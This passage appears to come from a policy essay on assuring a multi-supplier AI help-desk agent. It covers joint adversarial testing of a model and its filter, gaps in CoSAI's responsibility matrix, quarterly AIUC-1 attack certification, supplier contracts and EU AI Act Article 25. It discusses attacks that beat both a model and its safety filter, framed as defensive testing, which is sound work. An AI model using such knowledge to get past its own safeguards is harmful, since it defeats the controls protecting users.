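A modest test may not be enough. If every attack that beats the model also beats the filter, 1,000 test attacks would all fail about 14% of the time. D might then wrongly conclude that the agent was safe.

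D could get a clearer answer by asking A for the attacks that beat its model and sending only those through B's filter. If the filter misses roughly a tenth of them, the two defences fail more or less independently. If it misses nearly all of them, D can't rely on the filter as a second defence. A hundred such attacks would be plenty to tell these cases apart, but A would have to agree to share them.

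None of the suppliers has to do this work to meet its own targets, so someone needs to be made responsible for it. CoSAI's framework comes close to doing that. Its platform layer lists "AI System Adversarial Testing" but names no party for it, although every other entry in the list starts with one. CoSAI also describes this as testing against known attacks, which wouldn't show how the agent copes with an attacker who adapts.

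A defender of these matrices could fairly reply that they are meant to organise assurance, not replace testing. CoSAI describes its framework as a complement to standards for managing AI risk, and the framework's evidence requirements include several kinds of test. D can use a matrix to look up which company should supply each piece of evidence and which one to call when a test fails. Without it, D might discover a fault in the filter through testing and then need weeks to find out who should fix it.

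That is a good argument for having a matrix, but the combined test needs its own row. D's row could list who runs the test, which suppliers must help, what failure rate D will accept, and which changes require a new test. A new model from A should be one of those changes, because it could affect which attacks get past both the model and the filter.

The Cloud Security Alliance is also moving towards testing. It says its registry can now display AIUC-1 certification, which involves attacking a company's agent every quarter. If D bought a finished agent with this certification, it would have evidence about a working agent rather than separate parts, although the testers wouldn't have used D's settings and tickets. The CSAI Foundation, a non-profit that grew out of the Alliance's work on AI safety, is preparing a catastrophic-risk annex to STAR for AI. Security Boulevard reports that the annex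 will include criteria for testing whether controls hold up against jailbreaks and other attacks, and that pilot assessments will follow. The work runs until the end of 2027.

### What contracts and law add

If the agent fails, D will want it fixed and may want compensation. CoSAI's framework doesn't define consequences for failure, so CoSAI advises companies to cover consequences and remedies in their contracts at each layer boundary.

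Naming C in D's spreadsheet probably gives D little to enforce unless C has agreed to the assignment. A contract could include the matrix and add what it lacks, such as D's right to test C's service, a deadline for repairs, and a payment from C if it lets a changed connector through. The payment gives C a reason to do the work, but it won't undo a leak, and the dental practice isn't a party to the contract.

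Article 25 of the EU AI Act will require some of these agreements once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply. The provider of a high-risk AI system will need a written agreement with any third party that supplies tools, services, components or processes used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

D's help desk would probably fall outside those rules anyway, because answering IT questions isn't one of the uses the Act treats as high-risk. But if D built a similar agent to screen job applicants and used it under its own name, D would be the provider of a high-risk system, and E's connector would be a tool in it. D and E would then have to agree on terms in writing, even though none of the three frameworks gives E a role of its own.

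Article 25 doesn't set an acceptable failure rate or specify who pays after an attack. It also exempts third parties that release tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, so the volunteers who publish an open-source agent framework wouldn't need an agreement with D. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, so A would still need an agreement with D even if it released its model under such a licence.
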